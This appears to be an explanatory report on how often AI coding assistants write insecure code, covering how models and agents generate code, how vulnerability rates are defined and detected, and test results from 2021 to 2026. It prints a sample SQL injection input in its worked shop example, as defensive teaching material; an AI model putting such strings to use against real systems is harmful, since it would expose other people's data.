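# How often AI coding assistants write insecure code, and why

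## How coding assistants work and what makes code insecure

A coding assistant is a language model that people use to write or change program code. Since 2021, researchers have measured how often the resulting programs contain security flaws, which are mistakes that let people read, change or run things the program's owner never meant them to. They have found high rates with most test suites. Those rates are easier to interpret with some knowledge of how a model produces a line of code, and how a line can work and still be unsafe.

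### How a language model writes a program

A language model is software that continues text. It calculates a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next in a passage. The surrounding software adds one of the more likely tokens to the passage, and the model calculates again. A 200-line program takes a few thousand of these steps. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce a safe program on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next.

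The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists GitHub, where programmers share their projects, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow among the sources of programming data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Public code includes both careful and careless work, but it is hard to determine how much the careless work explains insecure output.

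In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model requests paired with good answers. They then score its attempts at tasks, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores come from people who compare answers, and others come from automatic checks, such as running the program against a set of tests. Such tests reward code that works, but they reward secure code only if someone included a test for security.

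Training data also has an end date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has seen little or nothing from after it. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. Knowledge of the last few months before the cutoff can be less reliable. For a model released in November 2025, Anthropic lists training data up to August 2025 but "reliable" knowledge only up to May, probably because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens. The gap between cutoff and release is now short for some models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives a cutoff of May 2026 for a model that came out on July 24. But the company plans to keep that model available until at least July 2027, when its knowledge will be fourteen months old. Models that search the web can make up some of the difference.

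### Completion, chat and coding agents

The earliest widely used assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, suggested the rest of the line or the next few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored the suggestion. With chat assistants, people describe what they want in ordinary language, get a block of code and paste it into their files.

A coding agent does more of the job. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to reach a goal. In rough outline, ordinary software around the model, called the "harness", sends it the task. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, change some lines or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, first asking the user's permission if the user wants that, and sends the result back to the model along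 with everything that came before. The loop ends when the model's reply says the task is complete. To add a feature, an agent might search the project for the relevant files, edit them, read the error message when the code fails to compile, correct the mistake and run the tests until they pass.

Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted agents by February 2026, based on traces that agents often leave, such as instruction files in a project or a line naming the agent as co-author of a change. The popularity of individual tools changes quickly. JetBrains (2026), which makes software for programmers, found that the share of developers using Copilot had dropped from 29% to 21% in a year, while the share using OpenAI's agent Codex rose from 3% in January 2026 to 16% by the middle of the year. The forms also overlap, since Copilot now includes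 an agent.

The form of the assistant matters for security mostly because it affects how much a person reviews, and when. A programmer who accepts completions looks at each one, at least briefly, while an agent can edit a dozen files, change settings and install libraries before anyone reads the result. The agent relies on feedback from its tools, and if the project has no security tests, passing every test is little evidence that the code is secure.

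### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the OWASP Top 10

Security specialists distinguish a type of mistake, called a weakness class, from a particular case of it. The standard catalogue of types is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list hosted by the American non-profit MITRE. Each class has a number. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text from outside the program becomes part of a database command.

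A known vulnerability is a particular flaw in a particular product or library version, publicly catalogued under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. GCVE's *CWE-89*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 27,427 vulnerabilities that refer to this one class of weakness. Newly generated code may well contain a CWE-89 weakness, but it will have no CVE number because nobody has had time to find and catalogue the flaw. Researchers who test generated code therefore mostly sort the flaws they find by CWE. They use CVE numbers when the generated program relies on older code that other people have already examined.

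The OWASP Top 10 is a coarser list, in which each entry covers many weakness classes. The Open Web Application Security Project publishes it as a ranking of the most serious risks to web applications. The 2025 edition, the first update in four years, ranks broken access control first, followed by security misconfiguration, software supply chain failures, cryptographic failures and injection, according to a summary by the security company Socket.

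### The same lookup written two ways

Suppose an online shop lets customers search their own past orders. Mira has logged in and types the name of a product. The program must now ask its database for the orders where the customer is Mira and the product is whatever she typed. Databases take such questions in a language called SQL, and a programmer might build the question by joining pieces of text:

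```python
def find_orders(customer, product):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
             + "' AND product = '" + product + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Or the programmer might leave gaps in the command and hand over the values separately, as parameters:

```python
def find_orders(customer, product):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?"
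    return db.execute(query, (customer, product)).fetchall()
```

If Mira types *lamp*, both versions return her lamp orders. The trouble with the first version is that the quotation marks around *lamp* are the only thing that tells the database where the typed text stops and the command resumes, and a user can type quotation marks too. Following the example in MITRE's *CWE-89*, suppose someone logged in as Mira searches for `lamp' OR 'a'='a`. The first version then sends this:

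```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'mira' AND product = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition is now true if a row is one of Mira's lamp orders or if the letter *a* equals itself. The latter is always true, so every row matches and the shop displays every customer's orders. In the second version, the database already has the complete command when the typed text arrives, so it looks for a product with that text as its name and finds none.

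| Text typed by the user | Joined text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| `lamp` | Mira's lamp orders | Mira's lamp orders |
| `O'Brien lamp` | Database error | Mira's orders for that product, if any |
| `lamp' OR 'a'='a` | Every customer's orders | No orders |

A functional test checks that a program gives the right answer. A typical one here would create an order for a lamp, search for "lamp" and check the result, and both versions would pass. Only a test that tries an attack, as in the table's last row, exposes the leak. A tester who happened to try a name with an apostrophe, as in the middle row, would see the first version fail, but could easily mistake this for a minor punctuation bug and patch it by treating apostrophes specially. MITRE warns that manual fixes of this kind help but don't make a program secure, and recommends parameters.

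An attacker can also do much worse than read other people's orders. On database servers that accept several commands at once, the attacker can end the first command early and add another that deletes the table. MITRE notes that in 2008 a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers because it worked against many different programs.

Code can work by handling the inputs people expect, but to be secure it must safely handle every input that anyone might send. Models have progressed much further in writing valid code than in writing secure code. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), nearly all the code that models wrote had correct syntax, but the average security pass rate, the share of programs in which Veracode's testing found no flaw, was 56%, compared with 55% in its first report. Veracode sells security testing, so it has an interest in the subject.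 A program with correct syntax can still give wrong answers, and the pass rate depends heavily on which tasks the testers chose and what they counted as a flaw.

### Three places where a flaw can enter

SQL injection is a flaw in program logic, the instructions that the programmer or the model writes. Many logic flaws involve no strange input. If the shop shows order number 1042 to any logged-in customer who asks for it, without checking whose order it is, the flaw is called broken access control, the top entry in OWASP's ranking. Information Security Buzz reports that nearly 4% of the applications in OWASP's data had at least one such weakness.

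A program's configuration can also make it insecure, even when the code is sound. The same shop might use parameters everywhere and check every order's owner, but leave a debugging page open to the public or keep its customer files in online storage that anyone can read. Security misconfiguration rose from fifth to second place in the 2025 list.

The third is the choice of library version. Programs rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other people maintain, and a project usually records which ones it needs. A line such as `cryptography==41.0.3` pins an exact version, so the installer fetches that release, including any vulnerabilities catalogued since its release. A model's training data cannot include flaws that came to light after its knowledge cutoff. Hipolito (2025), in *OWASP updates Top 10 list, supply chain risks now top concern*, reports that OWASP's new supply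 chain category replaces "Vulnerable and Outdated Components" and covers more of the route by which outside code reaches a program.

ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes the new edition as shifting emphasis from traditional coding errors to supply chains and configuration. This matters for measuring coding assistants because a tool that checks only the `find_orders` function will pass the version with parameters, even if the shop runs it on an outdated database library with the debugging page open.

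### How much code AI now writes

The broadest recent survey, JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said agents had written about 47% of it entirely, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Answers varied widely, with around 22% of developers letting agents generate more than four fifths of their code and 23% still writing most of theirs by hand.

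Some AI companies report higher shares for their own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reports that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated and approved by engineers. Both companies sell coding assistants and are not typical employers. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share also depends on which code is counted, for instance whether throwaway scripts are included. Anthropic's leaders have cited figures of 90% or more that include such scripts.

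More code also means more to review. At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged.

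## What a vulnerability rate counts

The claim that 40% of AI-written code is insecure goes back to an early test of GitHub Copilot. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot programming scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. We can infer little about code in general from that rate unless we know how often ordinary programming resembles those scenarios. A vulnerability rate has no definite meaning until the researchers state which tasks they set, which programs they counted in the denominator, how they detected flaws, and what they put in the prompt about security.

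### Different rates from the same hundred programs

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks. Of these programs, 80 pass their functional tests, but only 36 of the 80 are secure and the other 44 contain a security flaw. Of the 20 that fail their functional tests, 14 have no security flaw and 6 have one.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability rate, all programs | (44 + 6) / 100 | 50% |
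| Vulnerability rate, working programs only | 44 / 80 | 55% |
| Security pass rate | (36 + 14) / 100 | 50% |
| Secure-and-working rate | 36 / 100 | 36% |

All of these are correct, and so is the statement that 64% of the tasks lack a secure, working solution. The security pass rate, the kind of figure behind Veracode's 56%, counts the 14 broken programs as passes, and even a function that does nothing would get a perfect score.

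This matters a lot for methods that try to make models write safer code. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, a 2026 comparison of such methods, CodeQL, a static analysis tool (one that checks code without running it), found no flaw in 54.6% of the programs written with a method called SafeCoder. Only 10.2% of the programs both worked and passed all the analysers used in the study. Part of that drop comes from using more analysers, but 37% to 60% of the programs were broken, depending on the method, and the analysers disproportionately rated these secure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that some methods delete the code where the flaw would have been, or produce junk.

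One remedy is to count only working programs, as *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) does. But then a method can look better because it fails on some tasks. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), Farinha had Claude Opus 4.5 write 28 applications from BaxBench, a benchmark that runs real exploits against complete web applications. With a list of security requirements from Farinha's own system, the share of working applications that withstood every exploit rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so the number that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18.

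A rate's name is not a reliable guide to what it counts. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, use "func-sec" for the share of solutions that work and are secure. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* uses the same label for a vulnerability rate, so a high value is good in the first paper and bad in the second.

Researchers must also decide how many attempts to allow. Santos de Moura and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is both working and secure, with *k* set to 1 and to 50. Allowing 50 attempts tests whether a model can produce a secure solution at all. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code, instead uses the share of programs with at least one flaw, because developers often can't tell which attempt is safe. It also reports the average number of flaws per program, so a program with five flaws counts five times.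 Neither measure reflects severity. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) notes that a simple count gives a missing security header the same weight as a flaw that lets an attacker take over accounts.

### How detector errors change the result

Now suppose the true vulnerability rate is 50%, and the researchers use a detector that catches 80% of flawed programs and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 100 programs it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 5, so the researchers report 45%. In general:

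reported rate = (share of flawed programs caught × true rate) + (share of clean programs flagged × (1 − true rate))

The result of 45% is close to the true rate of 50%, even though the detector missed ten flawed programs. If the true rate were 10%, the same detector would give 17%, because it would have many more clean programs to flag by mistake. It understates rates above about 33% and overstates rates below that. If a model's true rate fell from 50% to 10%, its measured rate would fall only from 45% to 17%.

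The 80% in this example is realistic for a good detector, and many detectors do worse. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a figure of 79%, compared with human labels, for the detector in CyberSecEval, a widely used security benchmark.

### Static analysis

Static analysers look for risky patterns, and the more advanced ones trace data from an untrusted source, such as a search box, to a dangerous operation, such as a database command. They are cheap to run and give the same answer each time. *ZeroFalse* (2025) explains that they often assume every path through a program can occur, and so raise alarms about paths that cannot. Analysers also need a rule for each flaw. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that pattern-based rules cannot detect missing authorisation checks. For example, such a rule cannot express that one customer should not see another's order.

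Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, measured both missed flaws and false alarms. Their reviewers checked 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o and found that 39% contained the weakness the task was meant to test. The analyser Semgrep flagged a similar share, 40%, but it caught only 54% of the flawed programs, and 48% of its alarms were wrong. By those figures, it missed roughly 200 flawed programs and flagged roughly 200 clean ones, so the errors cancelled out in the total. CodeQL flagged only 20% of the programs and caught 34% of the flawed ones.

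The gap between detection methods can be even larger. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that, in one set of Copilot programs, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% and manual inspection found it in 74%. This makes it risky to compare rates across studies, because a difference of 20 or 30 percentage points could come entirely from the detection methods.

*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) tested whether programs that had passed static analysis could be exploited. Of 1,355 Python programs, 654 produced no warning from Semgrep or from Bandit, another analyser. A language model identified 394 suspected flaws in these 654, and an agent that wrote and ran exploits confirmed 120 of them, in 83 programs, or 13% of those that had passed. Most of the confirmed flaws came from a single dataset of adversarial scenarios, so the 13% is a poor guide to ordinary code. The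 results still show that a clean scan is weak evidence of security. For example, neither analyser flagged a missing authorisation check anywhere in the collection, but the agent confirmed six cases.

### Formal verification

Formal verification tools translate code into logical formulas and search for an input that breaks a rule. They can find arithmetic errors that other tools overlook. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) applied their company's tool to 3,500 programs from seven models and flagged 55.8%. They had mathematical proofs for 1,055 findings and based the others on pattern matching. In a smaller experiment, six standard static tools together found only 2 of 90 proven flaws.

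A proof holds only under the assumptions in the formula, though. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran a verifier called ESBMC on 8,918 C++ programs. It reached a verdict on only 40% of them. On most of the rest, it ran out of time or could not read the code. It checked only the first ten iterations of each loop, so it passed a program whose counter overflows after about two billion. It also allowed any input, including values that the task ruled out, which leads it to report flaws that no valid input would trigger.

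Mahmud and colleagues compared these results with those of sanitizers, tools that check a running program for memory and arithmetic errors. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, ESBMC flagged 1,280 and the sanitizers flagged 657, but only 120 programs were on both lists. The two methods also gave different results on whether the AI or the human programs were worse.

### Exploits and hidden security tests

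Researchers can also run the program and attack it. A security test hidden from the model typically sends a crafted input to a single function and checks the result. BaxBench's exploits attack a whole application in a similar way. A successful attack is strong evidence of a real flaw, so these methods raise few false alarms.

Security tests can miss a lot, however. Farinha notes that each BaxBench scenario has only one to four security tests and the whole benchmark covers 13 types of weakness. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that serious flaws often sit on rarely used paths, such as error handling, so when an automated attacker misses one, it has often just not reached that code. Someone with a better model or more patience may still find the flaw.

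Tests can also penalise safe programs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that a test may reject a secure program because it behaves differently from the expected solution. In Farinha's experiment, one application would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied, and another rejected the password `pass1`. Both counted as functional failures. Strict programs can also block the tests. Of the 28 applications written with the security requirements, 10 had no complete security result, compared with 5 of those written without them.

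### Human reviewers and language models as judges

Human review is usually the standard for judging the other methods, so its own error rate is hard to measure. Firouzi and Ghafari's two reviewers agreed closely on the 108 programs that both checked, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But both could have missed the same subtle flaws, and they checked each program for only one weakness, so a program they labelled secure may have had others.

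A language model is a much cheaper judge and can look for flaws that nobody has written a rule for. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judge agreed with two security PhD students on 48 of 50 findings. But it only had to decide whether each finding matched a known flaw, which is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is safe. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that model judges' verdicts vary widely with the prompt and context, and that these judges don't directly observe the program running.

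Farinha found clear mistakes by GPT-4o, the judge in a benchmark called DualGauge. In two tasks, the code had not run under the test, but GPT-4o read it and marked every security test as passed. In another task, a program that had to compute an enormous Fibonacci number ran until the test software stopped it after 60 seconds. GPT-4o marked that test as passed too, although it was meant to catch endless computation.

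Some studies use different detectors for different weaknesses. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, used CodeQL for some weakness classes and GPT-4o for six that CodeQL had failed to find, including SQL injection. They told GPT-4o to report only high-confidence flaws, which probably lowered the count. GPT-4o was also one of the seven models tested, so some of the code it checked was its own.

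### When an attacker cannot use a flaw

A detector can correctly report a flaw that no attacker can exploit. A typical case in Blain and Noiseux's study is a C program that reserves memory for `n` four-byte numbers. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the multiplication overflows in 32-bit arithmetic and gives 4, so the program reserves four bytes for a billion numbers and then writes far beyond them. The proof of this flaw assumes that `n` can take any value. The attack is impossible if the rest of the program never allows more than 1,000 numbers, and this multiplication would not overflow in 64-bit arithmetic.

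Other software can also prevent a flaw from being exploited. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven selected flaws and succeeded with six. The seventh would have let a malicious zip file write files outside the intended folder, but Python 3.12 blocked it.

Failure to exploit a flaw doesn't prove that it is harmless. In Pourleyli and colleagues' experiment, 208 of the 394 suspected flaws did not trigger, but a better attack might have worked on some of them. A harmless flaw can also become dangerous when someone copies the function into a program that lacks the check that protected it. Counting such flaws therefore makes sense when measuring how carefully a model writes code, but it inflates an estimate of how many programs an attacker could break into today.

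### Tasks and prompts

Researchers usually choose tasks in which a particular flaw is possible, since otherwise they would need very large samples. Morkonda and colleagues used 81 prompts, each meant to draw out one of 12 weakness classes. Suppose a model produces a certain flaw in 50% of such tasks, but that flaw is possible in only 5% of everyday tasks. The overall rate for this flaw is then 50% of 5%, or 2.5%. Other weakness classes would add more flaws.

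A vulnerability rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Blain and Noiseux set equal numbers of tasks in five categories, and the rates ranged from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. Without the integer and memory categories, the same models would have averaged about 42% instead of 55.8%.

Finally, a prompt can include part of the answer. One of Morkonda and colleagues' tasks on protecting credentials includes instructions to hash the password and add a random salt, which is much of the defence. General advice seems to help less. In a 50-task experiment by Blain and Noiseux, an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow reduced the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%. In BaxBench's published results, a reminder that named the weaknesses under test raised Claude Opus 4.5's secure-and-working rate from 56.1% to 68.6%. Santos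 de Moura and colleagues left out security instructions to reflect ordinary use. As Farinha points out, a low score on such a test may mean that the model cannot write the defence, or that it did not recognise that one was needed.

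## Rates on short test tasks from 2021 to 2026

In October 2026, Veracode tested 18 models on short programming tasks and found an average security pass rate of 62%, up from 56% in July. Veracode (2026) described the increase as the first meaningful gain since it began publishing these tests in 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, at 73%. The weakest models still scored between 44% and 50%, as Vonk (2026) notes in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

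Most researchers who have run such tests since 2021 chose their own tasks and detectors, but Veracode has kept its method largely the same while the models changed.

### How Veracode's test works

Each task is a single function with a piece missing. In an example from Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), a Python function connects to a database, and a comment marks the gap where the code should look up the user whose ID matches a given value. The model is told to fill the gap, with no mention of security. It can insert the ID into the database command as text or pass it as a parameter, the same two options as in the `find_orders` example. Veracode compiles the result if necessary and runs its own static analyser on it.

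The 80 tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weakness classes, with five tasks for each combination. Two of the classes are SQL injection and weak cryptographic algorithms. The third is cross-site scripting, in which a program puts untrusted text into a web page without neutralising it, so a visitor's browser may run the text as code. The fourth is log injection. For example, if a shop records failed logins by name, someone can add a false entry to the log by typing a name that contains a line break followed by "admin logged in".

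Veracode chose vulnerability classes that have both secure and insecure solutions and for which it considers its analyser very accurate. It left out path manipulation, for example, because the right check depends on which files an application is supposed to open. These choices make the results easier to interpret but narrow the test, which has no tasks on broken access control, the top entry in OWASP's ranking.

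Veracode does not test whether the programs work. It checked a small subset by hand and found that programs were extremely rarely secure only because they did nothing useful. Its pass rates measure only security, so they are not comparable with results that also require the code to work. Ilya Kabanov, for example, found that four leading models gave working and secure answers to only 24% to 36% of tasks (reported in Lagonsin 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*).

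Veracode's analyser, like many others, ignores the conditions under which a step runs, so it could flag as insecure a function that logs a name only if it contains no line break. Veracode, which sells the analyser, considered the results accurate enough to skip manual review, and it gives no error rates for the four classes.

### Two easy classes and two hard ones

Rates differ enormously between the classes, which the average does not show. The table combines the 2025 report, Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode's July 2026 results and the October figures that Vonk compiled.

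| Round | Average pass rate | Cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 86% | 80% | 14% | 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 87% | 84% | 18% | 13% |

For SQL injection and cryptography, the secure option is always correct. Query parameters, for example, are safe whether or not the input is malicious, so a model needs no information about the input to use them. For the other two classes, the program has to sanitise text from untrusted people, but the source of the text is often unclear from a single function. A variable might hold a stranger's comment or a fixed label from elsewhere in the program. Veracode acknowledges that the models cannot determine the source from the tasks. The models sanitise the text only occasionally, often when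 a variable has a familiar name such as `username`.

So half of Veracode's tasks measure whether a model adds a protection when it cannot tell whether one is needed. Adding it is sensible, because whoever writes a function rarely controls who will call it later. But leaving it out is weaker evidence of a real flaw than building an SQL command from joined text, because the omission is harmless if the rest of the application supplies only trusted text. A coding agent with access to the whole project could also check where the text comes from, which these tasks don't allow.

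These two classes also explain most of the plateau at around 55%. A model that solved every cryptography and SQL injection task, but passed tasks in these two classes at their July 2026 rates of 15% and 12%, would score only 57%. To do much better, it would have to sanitize text of unknown origin more often.

The differences between languages are smaller, apart from Java. In October, Java's pass rate was 31%, while the other three languages ranged from 57% to 64%. Java's average was 28.5% in the 2025 report. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) describes Java as the only language with a clear upward trend over the past year, though at this pace it will take a very long time to catch up.

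### Why the averages do not add up

Vonk checked the arithmetic in Veracode's October results and found a discrepancy. The scores of the 18 models do average 62.1%, but the four class rates average 50.4% and the four language rates average 52.9%. If every class and every language has the same number of tasks, as in the 2025 design, the three averages should be nearly identical. Vonk suggests that Veracode may have used different weights or numbers of tasks, which it did not publish.

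The discrepancy existed before the October round. In the 2025 report, the class rates average about 48%, but the overall rate is 55%. Different task weights are unlikely to explain all of the gap, because in July 2026 Veracode reported averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models, and no weighting of those two figures produces the overall average of 56%. The breakdowns and the overall average probably cover different sets of models.

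One possibility is that the breakdowns pool all the models Veracode has tested since the series began, while the 62% covers only the latest 18. Veracode said in spring 2026 that it had tested more than 150. Suppose the July class rates describe 150 models and the October rates describe those 150 plus the 18 new ones. Adding 18 models can raise a pooled rate from 15% to 18% only if the new models do far better than the old ones:

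rate for the new models = (168 × 18% − 150 × 15%) / 18 = 43%

The same calculation gives the new models about 91% for cryptography, 90% for SQL injection and 18% for log injection. The four rates average 60%, close to the 62% that Veracode reported. This would resolve most of the discrepancy, but the calculation is rough. Rounding in the published figures could shift each result by several points, and the number of earlier models is uncertain.

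It would also change the interpretation of the October round. The published pass rate for cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%, but if the breakdowns are pooled, the newest models have improved a great deal on it and remain poor mainly at log injection. Separate results from August support this reading. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 50%, several times the published average. If each class has the same number of tasks, a model that passes 73% overall must also pass at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks combined.

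Part of the rise from 56% to 62% may come from the choice of models, since Veracode tested 11 in July and 18 in October. It is also unclear which models the July figure covers, because Veracode attributed the 56% to more than 100 models from four rounds of testing in its July announcement. If so, the comparison is between a few new models and a large group that includes some from 2023.

### How much a few tasks matter

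With 80 tasks and one attempt at each, a single task is worth 1.25 percentage points, so small differences between models mean very little. The best model of October 2026 did about as well as the best model of October 2025, since their scores of 73% and 72% both come to about 58 tasks. Veracode announced the 73% as a record that broke "the previous high of 68%", but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) also gives 72% as the previous year's best score.

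The August comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is another example. Sol's overall score was two points higher, at 70%, and the Python score rose from 70% to 85%. Veracode calls this a sharp improvement, but there are only 20 Python tasks, so 15 points is three tasks. The rise for cross-site scripting, from 50% to 60%, is two tasks. A model's output also varies between attempts, so changes this small could easily disappear if Veracode repeated the test.

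OpenAI reported much larger differences between the same two models on tests of offensive skill. Sol's score rose from 45.8% to 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro and from 47.9% to 73.5% on ExploitBench. A model can evidently get much better at finding and exploiting software flaws while the code it writes by default barely changes.

### The first test of GitHub Copilot

Pearce and colleagues published their test of Copilot, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in August 2021, about two months after GitHub opened the assistant to its first users. They wrote 89 scenarios, each an incomplete program that Copilot could finish in a secure or an insecure way, and asked for up to 25 completions of each. After removing duplicates and code that would not compile, they had 1,689 programs. They checked most of these with CodeQL and the rest by hand.

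The scenarios belonged to three separate experiments with different results:

| Experiment | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weakness classes in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one SQL injection task | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware designs in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

The overall rate of about 40% is the average over all the programs, so experiments that yielded more completions count for more. A quarter of the programs attempt essentially the same database query. In the first experiment, about 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. In C, the programmer has to manage memory, which makes possible several dangerous flaws that hardly ever occur in Python.

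In the second experiment, Pearce and colleagues changed small details of the prompt, such as the comments, the author's name and the surrounding code. Most changes had little effect, but when the file already contained a database query, Copilot tended to write a new one that matched it, whether it was secure or insecure. This is a good reason for Veracode to test functions in isolation, but the resulting rate may be too high for a careful project and too low for a careless one.

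### The replication and the drop to 27%

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of the experiment with newer versions of Copilot and found that 27% of the suggestions were vulnerable. In the original experiment, the rate for the same Python scenarios was about 37%, so the drop was around ten percentage points. People sometimes compare the 27% with the original study's overall rate of 40%, which also includes C and Verilog.

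This is one of the few early results that support a trend, because the scenarios and the main detector stayed the same. The improvement may not have come from the model, though. In early 2023, GitHub added a filter to Copilot that blocks common insecure patterns, including SQL injection and passwords written directly into the code. Such a filter can lower the product's vulnerability rate even if the model writes the same code as before. The scenarios had also been public for about two years, so anyone improving Copilot could have consulted them.

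### ChatGPT and 331,000 C programs

Studies of chat assistants soon produced higher rates. For *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* (2023), Khoury and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 21 programs in five languages. They designed each request around a particular weakness and examined the answers themselves. At first, 16 of the 21 programs (76%) were vulnerable. ChatGPT produced secure versions of seven of these after the researchers followed up with questions and requests for a fix.

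The study tested 21 programs, so each one changes the rate by almost five percentage points, and the researchers had chosen tasks where they expected trouble. The study is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT made a wide range of mistakes than that it made them 76% of the time. The rate also depends on when the researchers stop asking for changes, and it was 43% after their follow-up requests.

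In *How secure is AI-generated code*, first published in 2024, Tihanyi and colleagues instead used prompts that did not target a weakness. The prompts asked for many kinds of ordinary programs, such as simple games and text tools. They collected 331,000 C programs from nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini Pro 1.0 and several small open models. They ran the formal verifier ESBMC on every program and found that at least 62% were vulnerable. In an earlier collection of 112,000 programs from GPT-3.5, 51% were vulnerable.

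This result isn't directly comparable with Pearce and colleagues' 40%. It seems more alarming because nobody chose the tasks to provoke flaws, but whole programs offer many more opportunities for a mistake than a few missing lines, and one flaw anywhere makes the program count as vulnerable. A model can therefore write many vulnerable programs even if its error rate per decision is low. Suppose a program has ten places where a memory or arithmetic error is possible, and the model gets each one right 91% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 61% of such programs will contain at least one (1 − 0.91¹⁰).

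ESBMC also allows for any input, as in Mahmud and colleagues' later experiment, so it can report an overflow in a game that only its player will use. Tihanyi and colleagues say "at least" 62% because ESBMC did not finish analyzing every program. The figure is therefore a lower bound on what ESBMC would find with more time, but the share of programs that an attacker could exploit may be lower.

### Whether newer models write more secure code

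These studies found vulnerability rates of 40% in 2021, 27% and 76% in 2023, 62% in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. We can learn almost nothing about progress from these rates because both the detectors and the languages changed. The studies first tested C, Python and Verilog, then Python alone, then a mixture, then C alone, and finally Veracode's four languages.

Repeated tests are more informative. In Veracode's series, the share of code with correct syntax rose from about 50% for models released in 2023 to more than 95% in early 2026, while the security pass rate stayed between about 45% and 55%. The comparison is slightly biased because Veracode scans only code that compiles, and its charts leave out models that failed to produce valid code for at least half of the tasks. So the older models in the security trend are the better ones of their time.

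Following one developer avoids some of the problems with changing sets of models. The scores of Anthropic's Claude models in Veracode's tests hardly changed for a long time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 both scored 51%, Sonnet 4 scored 53%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. Veracode found no improvement in the 4.6 models either. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored 73% in October 2026, solving about 18 more of the 80 tasks than Sonnet 4.5, which is too large a difference to dismiss as noise.

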